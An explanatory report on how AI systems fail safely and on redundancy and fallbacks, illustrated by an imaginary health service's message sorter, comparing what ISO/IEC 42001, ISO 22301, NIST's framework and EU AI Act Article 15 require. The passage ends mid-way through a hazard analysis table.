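# Fail-safe behaviour and redundancy in AI systems: what management standards require and what running systems need

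## What failing safe means for an AI system

A system fails safe if, when it breaks down or meets a case outside its known limits, it moves to a state that does acceptably little harm. The idea is older than computing. On a railway semaphore signal, a cable pulls the arm up to "clear". If the cable snaps, the arm drops to "danger" under its own weight, and trains stop even if nobody has noticed the break. The designers knew which position was harmless and arranged for a likely fault to lead there.

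Software built around a machine-learning model has no physical force, such as gravity, to bring it to a harmless condition (a *safe state*) when it fails. Someone has to define that state, provide a way to detect failures, and arrange for something else to take over in time. Management standards and laws now require organisations that use AI to plan for failure, but a written plan does not by itself bring a running system to a safe state.

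The example here is an imaginary health service that receives 1,000 written messages from patients over a ten-hour day, or 100 an hour. It uses a language model, hosted by an outside company and reached over the internet, to sort each message into an urgent, nurse or routine queue. Staff read all three queues, so the model's sorting affects only who reads each message and how soon.

### Fault, error and failure

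Engineers of dependable systems distinguish between failures, errors and faults, although the words are interchangeable in ordinary speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides a widely used set of definitions. A *failure* is the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the cause of the error.

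Suppose a programmer limits the urgent queue's display to 20 messages and forgets to add a second page. This fault is dormant while the queue holds 20 messages or fewer. When a 21st message arrives, the list on the screen is missing an entry, which is an error. A failure occurs when a clinician opens the queue and does not see the message. If the queue shrinks before anyone looks, the error does not cause a failure.

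A failure in one system can also be a fault for another that depends on it. An outage at the company that hosts the model is a failure of the company's system and an external fault for the health service. The health service cannot prevent its supplier's faults, but it can aim for *fault tolerance*, which Avižienis and colleagues define as avoiding service failures in the presence of faults.

### Stopping, limping and carrying on

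Car engineers have argued most about what to call the different ways of coping with a fault. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, reviewed the literature, found the terms overlapping and sometimes contradictory, and proposed a scheme. A safe state, in their definition, is one in which the system "does not pose an unreasonable risk". For any combination of faults *f* they then assign a value *o(f)*:

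- *o(f)* = 1 if the system is in a safe state and still performs its function;
- *o(f)* = 0 if it is in a safe state and has stopped performing its function;
- *o(f)* = −1 otherwise.

A system with the value 0 is *fail-safe* for those faults, like the railway signal. With the value 1, the name depends on how well the system still performs. A combustion engine in limp-home mode moves the car at reduced speed, so it is *fail-degraded*. A steering system with two electric motors is *fail-operational* if either motor can turn the wheels with the full required force when the other fails. A system with the value −1 is *fail-unsafe*.

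Outside this scheme, some engineers use the term more loosely and call a system fail-operational if it maintains even a minimal level of service. This looser sense is more useful for something like message sorting, where the system can keep performing its essential function after a failure, perhaps more slowly.

Two points in the scheme matter well beyond cars. First, a label such as "fail-safe" applies to a system together with a particular combination of faults, so a claim that a product is fail-safe is incomplete unless it specifies the faults. Ten distinct faults give 1,024 combinations, including the one with no faults, and a claim about the whole system fails if the designers left even one combination uncovered. Second, nobody can judge whether a state is safe by looking at one component. A steering motor that goes limp when it detects a fault has failed safe as a motor, but whether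 the car is safe depends on the other motor.

When a check is unavailable, a system that *fails closed* blocks whatever the check would have examined, and a system that *fails open* lets it through. Neither is always right. An electric door that stays locked in a power cut keeps burglars out, but it can also trap people in a fire. If the health service put a malware filter in front of its inbox and the filter crashed, failing closed would protect the computers but delay every patient's message.

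### Redundancy, backup and fallback

Policies often treat redundancy, backups and fallbacks as one thing, and legislation sometimes blurs them too. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) points to a provision of the Act under which "technical redundancy solutions" include back-up plans. The differences are large for someone building a system. *Redundancy* means having more than one means of performing a function, running or ready to run. A *backup* is a stored copy from which someone can restore data, a model or a configuration. A *fallback* is the simpler system, rule or person that takes over from the AI model. A fallback that can do the whole job is also a form of redundancy, but a backup performs no function until someone restores it.

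Three mishaps at the health service bring out the difference:

| What happens | A second running copy of the model | A stored backup | A nurse who sorts by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data centre that runs the model loses power | Takes over, if it runs elsewhere | No help until there is a machine to restore it to | Takes over, more slowly |
| A technician overwrites the model's sorting instructions with a faulty version | No help if both copies load the same instructions | Brings back the good version, once someone notices | Covers the gap, once someone notices |
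| The model puts a message about chest pain in the routine queue | Probably makes the same mistake | Restores the same model | Helps only if something prompts the nurse to look |

The faulty instructions are a *common-cause failure*, a single cause that disables several supposedly separate means at once. The chest-pain message is a harder case because nothing has broken, so nothing triggers the switch to any of the three.

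### Why AI models strain the classical idea

Classical safety engineering was developed for parts that wear out, such as relays, whose failure rates and repair times engineers can measure. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out that software failures are instead systematic, arising from the design whenever the triggering conditions occur, so measuring random component failures reveals little about them. Language models add a further difficulty, because a model can send an urgent message to the wrong queue while the server, network and program code all work as intended, leaving no failed part to find.

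There is usually no alarm either. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, use the term *silent failure* for a confident but wrong output that comes with no crash, exception or error code. In the older vocabulary of Avižienis and colleagues, a silent failure is one in which the system delivers nothing at all, and AI researchers are describing an *unsignalled* failure. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) applies the term to robots that keep running and acting on a picture of the world that is no longer valid.

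Yang and Wang measured the effect in a driving simulator. They required a pedestrian detector to keep its confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames for any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead. In 100 ordinary scenes the detector was 99% reliable. In 100 scenes with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, it broke the requirement in 31 and gave no internal sign of trouble in any of them. Yang and Wang built those scenes to provoke known weaknesses, so 31% is not an estimate of the failure rate on real roads, but the lack of any internal warning does carry over.

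Text output can make this worse, because fluent writing looks competent. In *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, a study that used Japanese descriptions of symptoms, the model repeatedly failed to give suitably urgent advice when the symptoms included urgent warning signs. An evaluator who judged the answers only on plausibility and phrasing could easily have missed these failures.

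The third strain concerns what counts as correct. To show that a conventional safety function works, an engineer compares its behaviour with a specification. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) sets out the logic in a formula that goes back to Zave and Jackson:

*D*, *S* ⊨ *R*

If the assumptions about the environment (*D*) hold, a machine that meets its specification (*S*) will satisfy the requirement (*R*). At the health service, *R* might be that a clinician sees every urgent message in time. *D* would include the assumption that someone is watching the urgent queue. If that person goes home early, *R* is not met, even though the software met its specification.

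With a learned model, *S* itself is missing. Nobody can write down every combination of words that makes a message urgent, which is a large part of why people use a language model for the task. Standards Australia's edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, lists the "non-existence of an a priori specification" first among its verification problems. Developers rely instead on examples that people have labelled, which are a rougher guide. Two of the 31 failures in the simulator got past a purpose-built monitor because the detector had confidently classified a pedestrian as some other object, such as a statue, and no one had thought to write a rule against that. In medicine, the labels themselves are a matter of judgement. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026), which presents a benchmark for sorting patient messages, filtered its test data down to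 pairs in which one patient was clearly more urgent than the other, which makes the scoring cleaner but leaves out the close calls.

### Two meanings of robustness

ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard for AI, lists robustness among the objectives an organisation might set. Its Annex C, reproduced unchanged in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), describes robustness as the ability to perform comparably on new data and on data from training or typical operation. Article 15 of the EU AI Act uses the word differently, requiring high-risk AI systems to be resilient to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings. Nolte and colleagues add that machine-learning research mostly studies the robustness of *models*, whereas Article 15 applies to whole systems, including their databases,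 interfaces and network links.

A message sorter can have either property without the other. Suppose the model finds 90 of every 100 urgent messages in spring and 89 in autumn. Its performance is comparable on new data, but the service may still collapse the first time the connection to the supplier drops. Another model might do badly as soon as patients start describing a new illness, but be part of a system that detects the change and hands the messages to nurses. Comparable performance also need not be good. A model that finds 30 of every 100 urgent messages all year round is robust in the Annex C sense. So a buyer who is told that a supplier has done "robustness testing" may still not know what happens when something breaks.

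### The organisation and the running system

A *management standard* such as ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation plans, documents, checks and improves its work. An auditor checks whether the organisation meets them by reading documents, interviewing staff and looking at records, which the standard describes as evidence of results achieved. The standard is meant for organisations of any size that provide or use AI, so it is too general to specify how many minutes a message may wait in one clinic's inbox.

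A running system has properties that hold or fail within milliseconds or minutes. Yang and Wang write many of them in one form, "if *C* holds, then within Δ*t*, *R* must hold", or in the notation of temporal logic:

G(*C* → F<sub>[0,Δ*t*]</sub> *R*)

G stands for "always" and F for "at some point within the interval". In a car, *C* could be the detection of a hazard, *R* the braking and Δ*t* 100 milliseconds. For the health service, *C* could be that the model has returned no label, *R* that the message has reached a person, and Δ*t* a few minutes. A log, unlike an interview, can show that this held at a particular time. A *runtime monitor* is the component that checks inputs, outputs or system state during use and raises the alarm. *Runtime assurance* places a monitor, a switch and a trusted fallback around a component that is not fully trusted.

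Either level can be in order while the other is not. A hospital may have a signed continuity plan, trained staff and minutes of its annual review, and still let messages pile up because no one connected the alarm to a telephone. A small clinic's sorter may hand over within seconds even though the clinic has no written plan, but that may not last once the one person who understands the sorter leaves.

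A *functional safety standard*, such as ISO 26262 for road vehicles, sets requirements for the parts of a product whose correct working prevents injury, so it applies much more directly to the running system than a management standard does. A *harmonised standard* is a European standard that gives those who follow it a presumption of conformity with the law it covers, once it is cited in the EU's Official Journal.

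### Why switching the model off is not safe by itself

A dangerous machine is often safe when switched off, because a press without power won't crush anyone's hand. Switching off software that sorts patients' messages doesn't remove the danger, because the harm comes from delay, and a patient's illness keeps developing while the software is off.

English general practice shows that the danger is real. Since October 2025 practices have had to accept online requests from 8am to 6.30pm on weekdays. The doctors' union, the BMA, objected beforehand in *GPs in England give Health Secretary 48 hours to avoid dispute* (2025) that the online systems could not tell urgent queries from non-urgent ones. A later union survey of 1,341 GPs, reported in the doctors' magazine Pulse in *Over half of GPs say new online access changes have ‘negative effect’*, found urgent requests arriving "almost daily" despite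 clear instructions to patients. One request, received at 6.20pm, ten minutes before closing, concerned a patient who had a high fever, was bedbound and breathless, and needed an ambulance to hospital for treatment of sepsis. The union was in dispute with the government over the policy, so its percentages deserve some caution, but even one such request shows the danger.

The best guide to the number of such messages is *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a study of American patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Three physicians reviewed each of 2,000 real messages and judged 165 of them, or 8.2%, to contain a hazard. At that rate, the imaginary health service would receive about 82 hazardous messages a day, or eight an hour. The rate in an ordinary practice is probably lower, because these patients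 averaged four emergency visits a year and the study excluded purely administrative messages.

The same study shows why people must read every queue even when the model is working. GPT-5.5 flagged 53 of the 165 hazards and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 49. Both models have since had successors, but none of the tools or combinations in the study came close to the accuracy the researchers required for sorting without clinicians. A wrong label can also do more harm than a missing one. Staff who work through an inbox in order of arrival reach every message, but *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* warns that a message with a low ranking can stay at the bottom as newer ones keep arriving above it.

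Suppose the health service detects a problem at noon and switches the model off for two hours. If staff look only at the three queues, 200 messages collect unseen, and at the study's rate about 16 of them describe a hazard. Switching the model off has then made the service more dangerous, even though it stopped the model's mistakes. Yang and Wang give halting treatment *and alerting a clinician* as the fail-safe response of a medical device, and in this case the alert provides most of the protection. Staff have to act within the *time to harm*, the time between a fault and the harm it causes if nobody acts, which safety engineers call the fault tolerant time interval. If all 200 messages go to staff who know they are unsorted, the service is slower but may still be safe, provided staff reach the 16 in time.

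## What management standards and the EU AI Act ask for

Organisations that plan for AI failure draw mainly on international management standards, a framework from a US government agency, and the EU AI Act. All of these call for some preparation, but none sets a deadline for getting a patient's message to a person after the model stops working, and most let the organisation decide whether it needs a fallback.

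How binding a provision is depends on its auxiliary verb. Standards bodies reserve *shall* for requirements, *should* for recommendations, *may* for permissions and *can* for possibilities. EU laws also use *shall* for duties and *may* for permissions. An organisation that never tests its fallback would break the rule "The organisation shall test its fallback every month" but comply with "A failure plan can include a test of the fallback".

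### Risk treatment in ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, so its requirements bind only an organisation that claims to conform to it or has promised a customer that it will. Clause 6.1, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, requires such an organisation first to set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, and then to assess each risk's likelihood and possible consequences, including those for individuals and society. Clause 6.1.3 covers *risk treatment*, which means choosing what to do about a risk and selecting measures (in the standard's term, *controls*) to do it.

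At the health service, the steps for one risk might look like this:

1. The managers identify a risk that the supplier's model becomes unreachable during opening hours and urgent messages wait unseen.
2. They decide to reduce the risk, and choose an alarm and a rota of nurses who sort by hand.
3. They compare these controls with the 38 in Annex A, to check that they have missed nothing necessary. The comparison turns up A.8.4, a plan for telling users about incidents, and they add it so that staff will know when to stop relying on the queues.
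4. They write a *statement of applicability*, which lists the necessary controls and justifies what they included and excluded.
5. They write a treatment plan. The designated manager approves it and accepts the risk that remains.

None of the standard's 38 controls requires a fallback, so the managers came up with the rota of nurses themselves. The standard requires an organisation to identify any controls it needs beyond the list, and lets it design these itself or take them from elsewhere.

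Annex A's opening paragraph does not require organisations to use every control in the annex, even though the controls use "shall" and the heading labels the annex "normative", which normally marks a part of a standard that contains requirements. Organisations must still compare their own controls with those in the annex and give a reason for each one they leave out. Clause 6.1.3 accepts as a reason that the risk assessment did not find the control necessary.

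Annex B gives guidance on carrying out each control, and an organisation does not have to justify leaving any of it out. The health service would have to give a written reason for omitting the Annex A control on monitoring, but not for omitting the plan for managing failures that Annex B describes.

What the standard requires therefore depends heavily on the risk criteria, which the organisation writes itself. This freedom is reasonable, since a company that recommends films does not need standby staff, but the managers who judge a two-hour gap acceptable may be the same people who would have to pay for the nurses. Other clauses limit the freedom somewhat. Clause 6.1.4 requires an assessment of what the system could do to individuals, and clause 8.3 requires the organisation to carry out its treatment plan and verify that it works. A service that promised a rota but never checked whether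 the nurses responded would fall short of clause 8.3. However, a service could conform with no rota at all if it had accepted the two-hour gap in writing, with its manager's approval and within its own criteria.

### Monitoring, poor performance and failure plans

Control A.6.2.6 is the closest to daily operation. An organisation that adopts it must define and document what the AI system needs for ongoing operation, which *should* include at least monitoring, repairs, updates and support. Under the guidance in B.6.2.6, monitoring can look for general errors and failures, and also for *drift*, a change in the incoming data that gradually lowers performance even though the model has not changed. The organisation should have processes for responding to and repairing failures. It should also consider how well people or simpler systems do the same job, which for the health service would mean how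 well receptionists and nurses sorted messages before the model was introduced.

As an example of a performance target, the guidance mentions the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms in one number:

*F*<sub>1</sub> = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

*TP* is the number of urgent messages that the model correctly marks as urgent, *FP* the number of non-urgent messages that it wrongly marks as urgent, and *FN* the number of urgent messages that it misses. Suppose 80 of the day's 1,000 messages are urgent. One sorter marks 60 messages as urgent, 56 of them correctly, and misses 24 urgent ones. Another marks 120 messages as urgent, including all 80 urgent ones. Both have an F1 score of 0.8. In the standard's example, the organisation chooses F1 only after assessing the effects of false positives and false negatives. A health service that skipped this assessment could approve the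 sorter that misses 24 urgent messages a day.

B.6.2.6 also notes that some assessments can require deliberately introducing bad data or faulty processes to see how performance changes, which engineers call fault injection. This is the closest the standard comes to a test of what happens when something breaks, but it says only that some assessments "can" require it.

Three other passages of guidance deal with failure more directly. B.5.3, on documenting the system's impact, is very softly worded. It lists predictable failures, their effects and the measures taken against them among the items that an organisation "should consider documenting".

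B.6.2.4 is firmer. If an organisation allows for conditions that can excuse a system from reaching its minimum performance, such as background noise for a speech recogniser, it should also document mechanisms for dealing with the poor performance that results. The health service, for example, might know that its model handles some languages badly, and could have a rule that sends every message in those languages straight to a nurse. That rule would be a fallback for particular inputs, although the guidance does not specify what form the mechanism should take.

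The plan for managing failures appears in B.6.2.7, which covers technical documentation. The plan can include rolling back to an earlier version, turning off features, an update process, or notifying customers and users. Rolling back doesn't help when the supplier has an outage, and turning off a feature leaves its work undone. The health service could therefore include all of these measures in its plan and still have nobody sorting messages during an outage.

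Redundancy appears only in B.9.3, which lists "robustness and redundancy" among the objectives an organisation might adopt for responsible use. If an organisation adopts this objective, it should put mechanisms in place to achieve it; otherwise, it has nothing further to do about redundancy.

The words "fail-safe" and "backup" do not appear in the standard's clauses or annexes. The standard still implies backups, because rolling back to a version requires a stored copy of it. Annex C comes close to the idea of a safe state by describing safety as the expectation that a system will not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. But Annex C is only informative, and no clause requires an organisation to name the state its system should reach after a failure.

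The passages about suppliers matter as much for a service that depends on a hosted model. Clause 8.1 requires an organisation to make sure that relevant products and services from outside are "controlled". Under B.10.3, if a supplier's system does not perform as intended, the organisation should require the supplier to correct it. This gives the health service a reason to write a complaint clause into its contract, but that clause would not provide another way to sort messages while the supplier repairs the system.

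### Keeping services available: ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO 22301

ISO/IEC 42001's Annex D encourages organisations to combine the standard with others, and first discusses ISO/IEC 27001, on information security. The 2022 edition of that standard explicitly covers backup and redundancy. Control 8.13 requires organisations to keep backup copies of information, software and systems, and to test the copies regularly. Control 8.14 requires enough redundancy in information-processing facilities to meet the organisation's availability requirements. Control 5.30 requires the organisation to plan, maintain and test the readiness of its information technology for business continuity. As in ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation can exclude a control if it justifies the exclusion in a statement of applicability.

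Control 5.29 concerns keeping information secure *during* a disruption, though it is easy to mistake for a continuity requirement. If the health service printed its messages on paper while the computers were down, it would cover keeping those sheets away from other patients, but not whether anyone read them in time.

These controls are more specific about backups and redundant equipment than anything in ISO/IEC 42001, but their purpose is to keep facilities and information available. ISO/IEC 42001 borrows a definition of information security as the preservation of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Integrity here means that nobody has improperly altered or damaged the information, so a wrong label from a working model does not breach it. Two data centres that run the same model can therefore satisfy control 8.14 and still both put the chest-pain message in the routine queue.

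ISO 22301, the standard for business continuity management, fits the health service's problem more closely because it starts from the activity, not the equipment. For each activity, an organisation must work out how long an interruption can last before its effects become unacceptable. It then sets a shorter target time for resuming the activity at a minimum acceptable capacity, prepares plans, and runs exercises to test them. The maximum acceptable interruption resembles the time to harm, but it is measured from when the activity stops, which may be some time after the fault.

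The requirement about capacity is particularly useful because a continuity plan that records only how fast the nurses start sorting by hand can miss a growing backlog. Suppose the clinicians decide that no message should wait more than 30 minutes for a first look. The model fails and nurses take over at once, but they can sort only 60 of the 100 messages that arrive each hour. The backlog grows by 40 messages an hour and reaches 30 after 45 minutes. From then on, every new message waits more than half an hour.

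ISO 22301 also has a gap, because a continuity plan starts only after someone notices a disruption. If a model mislabels messages without anyone noticing, the activity continues and nobody starts the plan. ISO/IEC 42001 does not mention ISO 22301 in its list of related management standards or its bibliography, so a team that works only from the AI standard could easily miss it.

### The American framework

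The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary and describes outcomes that an organisation should reach. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) groups these outcomes under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Organisations may choose among the outcomes, and NIST stresses that they are not a checklist.

Measure 2.6 contains the plainest statement of fail-safe behaviour in any of these texts. The organisation demonstrates that the system is safe, that the remaining risk is within its tolerance, and that the system "can fail safely, particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits". The safety metrics also reflect real-time monitoring and response times for failures. An engineer can test whether a running system fails safely, whereas ISO/IEC 42001's failure plan is a document.

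Measure 2.6 leaves the organisation to define a safe failure, set the response time and decide its own risk tolerance. Map 2.2 adds that the organisation should document the system's knowledge limits. This is manageable for a camera that works only in daylight but much harder for a language model, which will label almost any text. The health service could list the languages, age groups and conditions on which it tested the model, and treat everything else as outside the limits.

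Govern 6.2 applies directly to a hosted model. It covers contingency processes for failures or incidents in third-party data or AI systems "deemed to be high-risk", and the organisation decides which ones qualify. Manage 2.4 covers the mechanisms and assigned responsibilities for superseding, disengaging or deactivating a system whose performance or outcomes do not match its intended use. In message sorting, superseding the model requires a replacement, whereas anyone with access can deactivate it and leave the inbox unattended.

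NIST is revising the framework, according to a notice above the 2023 text. A contract that cites "Measure 2.6" should specify version 1.0, because the numbering and wording could change.

### Is redundancy a duty under Article 15?

The EU AI Act is the only one of these texts with the force of law. Its robustness requirement is in Article 15(4), which the European Commission's *Article 15* web page prints in full beneath a short summary. The summary uses the word "should" for resilience. The summary has no legal force, and the Article itself uses "shall". Four statements in it bear on failure:

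- High-risk systems *shall* be as resilient as possible to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, particularly those that arise from interaction with people or other systems.
- Technical and organisational measures to achieve this *shall* be in place.
- Technical redundancy solutions are one way in which a system *may* achieve robustness.
- Those solutions *may* include backup or fail-safe plans.

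On an ordinary reading, providers must make their AI systems resilient, but they may use either redundancy or other means that achieve the same resilience.

The next paragraph, Article 15(5), supports this reading. Under it, technical solutions to attacks on AI systems "shall include, where appropriate," measures against manipulated training data, deceptive inputs and similar threats. A provider must therefore include such measures whenever they are appropriate. The legislators could have used the same wording for redundancy in Article 15(4), but they wrote "may include".

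The best argument for a stricter reading rests on the phrase "as resilient as possible". If a provider could add a second means of performing the function at modest cost and chose not to, its system is arguably less resilient than it could have been. There is no agreement on how far the phrase goes: it might mean everything technically achievable, or everything reasonable given the cost and the risk. Courts have not had to decide because the duty does not yet apply.

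Whether a provider needs redundancy also depends on the fault. A provider can make a sorter more resilient to misspelt messages without redundancy, by testing and improving the model. But if the supplier's data centre goes down, only another system or a person can sort the next message. So although Article 15(4) does not require redundancy in general, for some faults a provider has hardly any other way to meet the duty of resilience. A rota of nurses could count towards this duty, because the Article covers organisational measures as well as technical ones.

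The EU AI Act describes fail-safe plans in Recital 75, one of the numbered introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the law's articles but create no duties themselves. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, *Recital 75*, describes these plans as mechanisms that let a system "safely interrupt its operation" when certain anomalies occur or when it operates outside predetermined boundaries. The recital gives these mechanisms only as an example of what a technical solution "may include".

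The recital ties failing safe to stopping, which is the value 0 in Stolte and colleagues' scheme. A halted message sorter fits the description only if people take over the sorting, but the recital does not mention a fallback. It also does not specify who sets the boundaries or how quickly the system must stop after crossing them.

### When the duty begins, and for whom

Article 15 applies to no one yet. High-risk systems were to come under it from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the date a few days before it arrived. The reasons given in the regulation are that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment procedures. There are now two dates:

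- 2 December 2027 for systems whose use appears in Annex III of the Act, such as those for recruitment or law enforcement;
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are, or form a safety component of, a product such as a medical device that already needs an outside assessment under EU product law.

If the health service were in the EU, either date could apply. Annex III includes emergency healthcare patient triage systems, and it is debatable whether an ordinary surgery inbox with an urgent queue is one. The sorter might also count as medical device software. If it fell into neither group, Article 15 would not apply. The amended dates include no special rule for a system in both groups, so a cautious provider would plan for December 2027.

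The Omnibus also changes which products containing AI count as high-risk. AI used solely for service efficiency, convenience or similar purposes unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. A component marketed as a time-saver is therefore still covered if patients would be harmed when it broke down. To apply this test, someone has to work out the consequences of a failure before deciding how to make the system fail safely.

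The Act will apply to a high-risk system already in use on the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. That is hard to judge for a sorter built on a hosted model, because the supplier may replace the model several times a year while the sorter looks the same to its users. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, and that would include the sorter if the health service is a public body.

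The amendments do not change the wording of Article 15, but they could limit how it applies to some products. A new Article 2(13) allows limits on specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 for products whose own safety laws already give equal or better protection. The Commission must specify the cases by 2 August 2027. This could affect medical devices, among other products. The Omnibus moves machinery to a separate regime under its own regulation.

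The duty falls on the *provider*, the organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A health service that writes its own sorting instructions for a general-purpose model and runs the result under its own name could well be the provider, even though another company trained the model. The Omnibus slightly strengthens the provider's position. Under the amended Article 25, a company that supplies a model for use in a high-risk system must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help it will give, and can now be fined if it does not. If someone else turns a company's general-purpose system into a high-risk one, that company must also disclose the system's known limitations and failure modes, unless it has clearly ruled out such use. These rules do not oblige the supplier to keep its service running or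 to offer a substitute when it stops.

### EN 18286 and the missing robustness standard

Article 15 is short because European standards are meant to supply the detail. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC published the first of these standards, EN 18286, in July 2026. It covers quality management systems for organisations that provide AI systems. It changes little for failure behaviour, despite the claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that "This standard changes everything", because it supports Article 17, on the provider's management system, and not Article 15.

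CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025) does not mention fail-safe behaviour, backups or redundancy. This is the draft circulated for comment in October 2025, and the final text may differ in detail. One annex matches the draft's clauses to Article 17, to monitoring after sale under Article 72, and to one sentence of Article 11 on technical documentation. Another annex assigns Article 15 to two separate standards, one on accuracy and robustness and one on cybersecurity.

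It is stricter than ISO/IEC 42001 in other ways relevant to failure. The provider must turn robustness into requirements that are complete, unambiguous and verifiable. Its test plans must include numerical limits or another verifiable measure for accepting results. A provider of a message sorter could meet these rules by writing "every message without a label reaches a nurse within five minutes". It could also meet them with "the F1 score is at least 0.8" and a robustness requirement about misspelt messages, neither of which covers an outage.

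The draft would also require a provider to report a death to the authorities within 10 days, and most other serious incidents within 15. The provider would also need procedures for customers to report incidents and suspend use of the system.

Published accounts differ on the legal weight of EN 18286. BSI, the British standards body, announced in July 2026 that the standard provides a presumption of conformity with the Act (*Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches*, 2026). In June, before the standard was published, a catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) marked it "Not Harmonized". The presumption depends on a current citation in the EU's Official Journal, so a buyer should check the list there rather than rely on a publisher's announcement. A citation would make little difference for fail-safe behaviour, because the presumption would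 cover only the articles listed in the standard's annex, and the draft annex did not list Article 15.

The draft standard for Article 15 has been split in two. It was originally Part 2, "Accuracy and robustness", of the series prEN 18229, where "prEN" marks a draft European standard. Work on Part 2 began in May 2025, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project list from the German standards body DIN. The comment period closed on 6 January 2026, according to *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025), from Serbia's standards institute, ISS. The committee then rearranged the series. Accuracy is now Part 4, and Part 1, which had also covered transparency and human oversight, now covers only logging, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* on StandICT.eu, a site that follows standards work. Robustness has become Part 5, which DIN lists as begun on 4 August 2026.

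DIN's catalogue still lists the 2026 version of Part 2 under the title "Accuracy and robustness", but the abstract describes a document about transparency, so the listing could mislead anyone buying drafts.

Less than 16 months separate the start of work on Part 5 from the date when Article 15 begins to apply to Annex III systems. Part 2 took almost eight months from the start of work to the close of comments, and EN 18286 took about nine months from its comment draft to publication. At roughly that pace, Part 5 would appear around the end of 2027 and would still have to be cited in the Official Journal. Reusing material from the old Part 2 may save the committee time, but Part 5 could also run late, as standards for the Act have before. It is unclear from the project's title whether the standard will require redundancy, define a safe state or set a method for choosing response times.

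In the meantime, a provider can still show that it complies with Article 15, but it has to make the case itself. Under the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, a provider that relies on its own technical solution must document and justify it, with objective evidence that the system meets each requirement. A health service in that position would need test results showing that messages reach a person in time when the model fails, and a certificate for its management system would not supply that evidence.

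### The texts compared

The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Text | Binding force | Content on failure | Left unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, clauses 6.1.3 and 8.3 | Voluntary; required of organisations that claim conformity | Risk treatment, statement of applicability, checks that the treatment works | Which failures to treat, and what level of risk is acceptable |
| ISO/IEC 42001, Annexes A and B | Organisations may exclude controls with a reason, and guidance without one | Monitoring and repairs; mechanisms for poor performance; a failure plan that can include rollback or turning off features; redundancy as a possible objective | Safe state, fallback, time limit for switching |
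| ISO/IEC 27001:2022, controls 8.13, 8.14, 5.29 and 5.30 | Voluntary; organisations may exclude controls with a reason | Tested backups, redundant facilities, security during disruption, readiness for continuity | Whether the model's output is correct |
| ISO 22301 | Voluntary; required of organisations that claim conformity | Longest tolerable interruption, target for resuming, minimum capacity, exercises | How to notice a model that is wrong but still running |
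| NIST AI RMF 1.0, Measure 2.6, Manage 2.4 and Govern 6.2 | Voluntary; under revision | Safe failure beyond knowledge limits; means to supersede or deactivate a system; contingency processes for third-party failures | Meaning of "fail safely", response times, risk tolerance |
| EU AI Act, Article 15(4) | Law for high-risk systems, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Duty to be as resilient as possible; redundancy, backup and fail-safe plans as options | How much resilience is enough, and for which faults |
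| EU AI Act, recital 75 | Aid to interpretation only | Safe interruption after anomalies or outside set boundaries | Who or what takes over, and how fast |
| EN 18286:2026 | Voluntary; presumption of conformity only if the Official Journal cites it | In the 2025 draft: verifiable robustness requirements, acceptance limits for tests, incident reports | Fail-safe behaviour, backup and redundancy |
| prEN 18229-5, Robustness | None yet; project begun on 4 August 2026 | No published requirements | Everything, until a draft appears |

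## Choosing the safe state and setting the failure target

Management standards leave each organisation to decide which failures to plan for and what should happen after one. Safety engineers make these decisions in a fixed order. They start with *hazard analysis*, in which they list the ways the system can fail and trace the harm from each. They then choose a safe state for each operating condition, and finally set a tolerable failure rate and a time to harm.

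### From failure to harm

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, takes its definitions of functional safety terms from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. *Harm* is injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. A *hazardous event* is one that may result in harm. At the health service, the hazardous event is an urgent message going unread for too long, and several failures can lead to it.

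Engineers have two common ways to find those failures. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they take each component in turn and ask how it could break. In a hazard and operability analysis, they apply guide words such as "no", "late" and "more" to whatever flows through the system. Guide words suit the message sorter better, because a language model can go wrong without any part breaking.

| Guide word | Failure | How harm could follow |
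|---|---|---|
| No | The model returns no label | The message joins no queue, and nobody opens it |
| Late | The label takes 40 minutes to arrive | The message waits before it joins a queue |
| Other than | An urgent message gets a routine label | Staff reach it hours later |
| Part of | The connection cuts off a long message | The label ignores a symptom near the end |
| More | The model labels nearly everything urgent | About eight hazardous messages an hour wait among 92 others |

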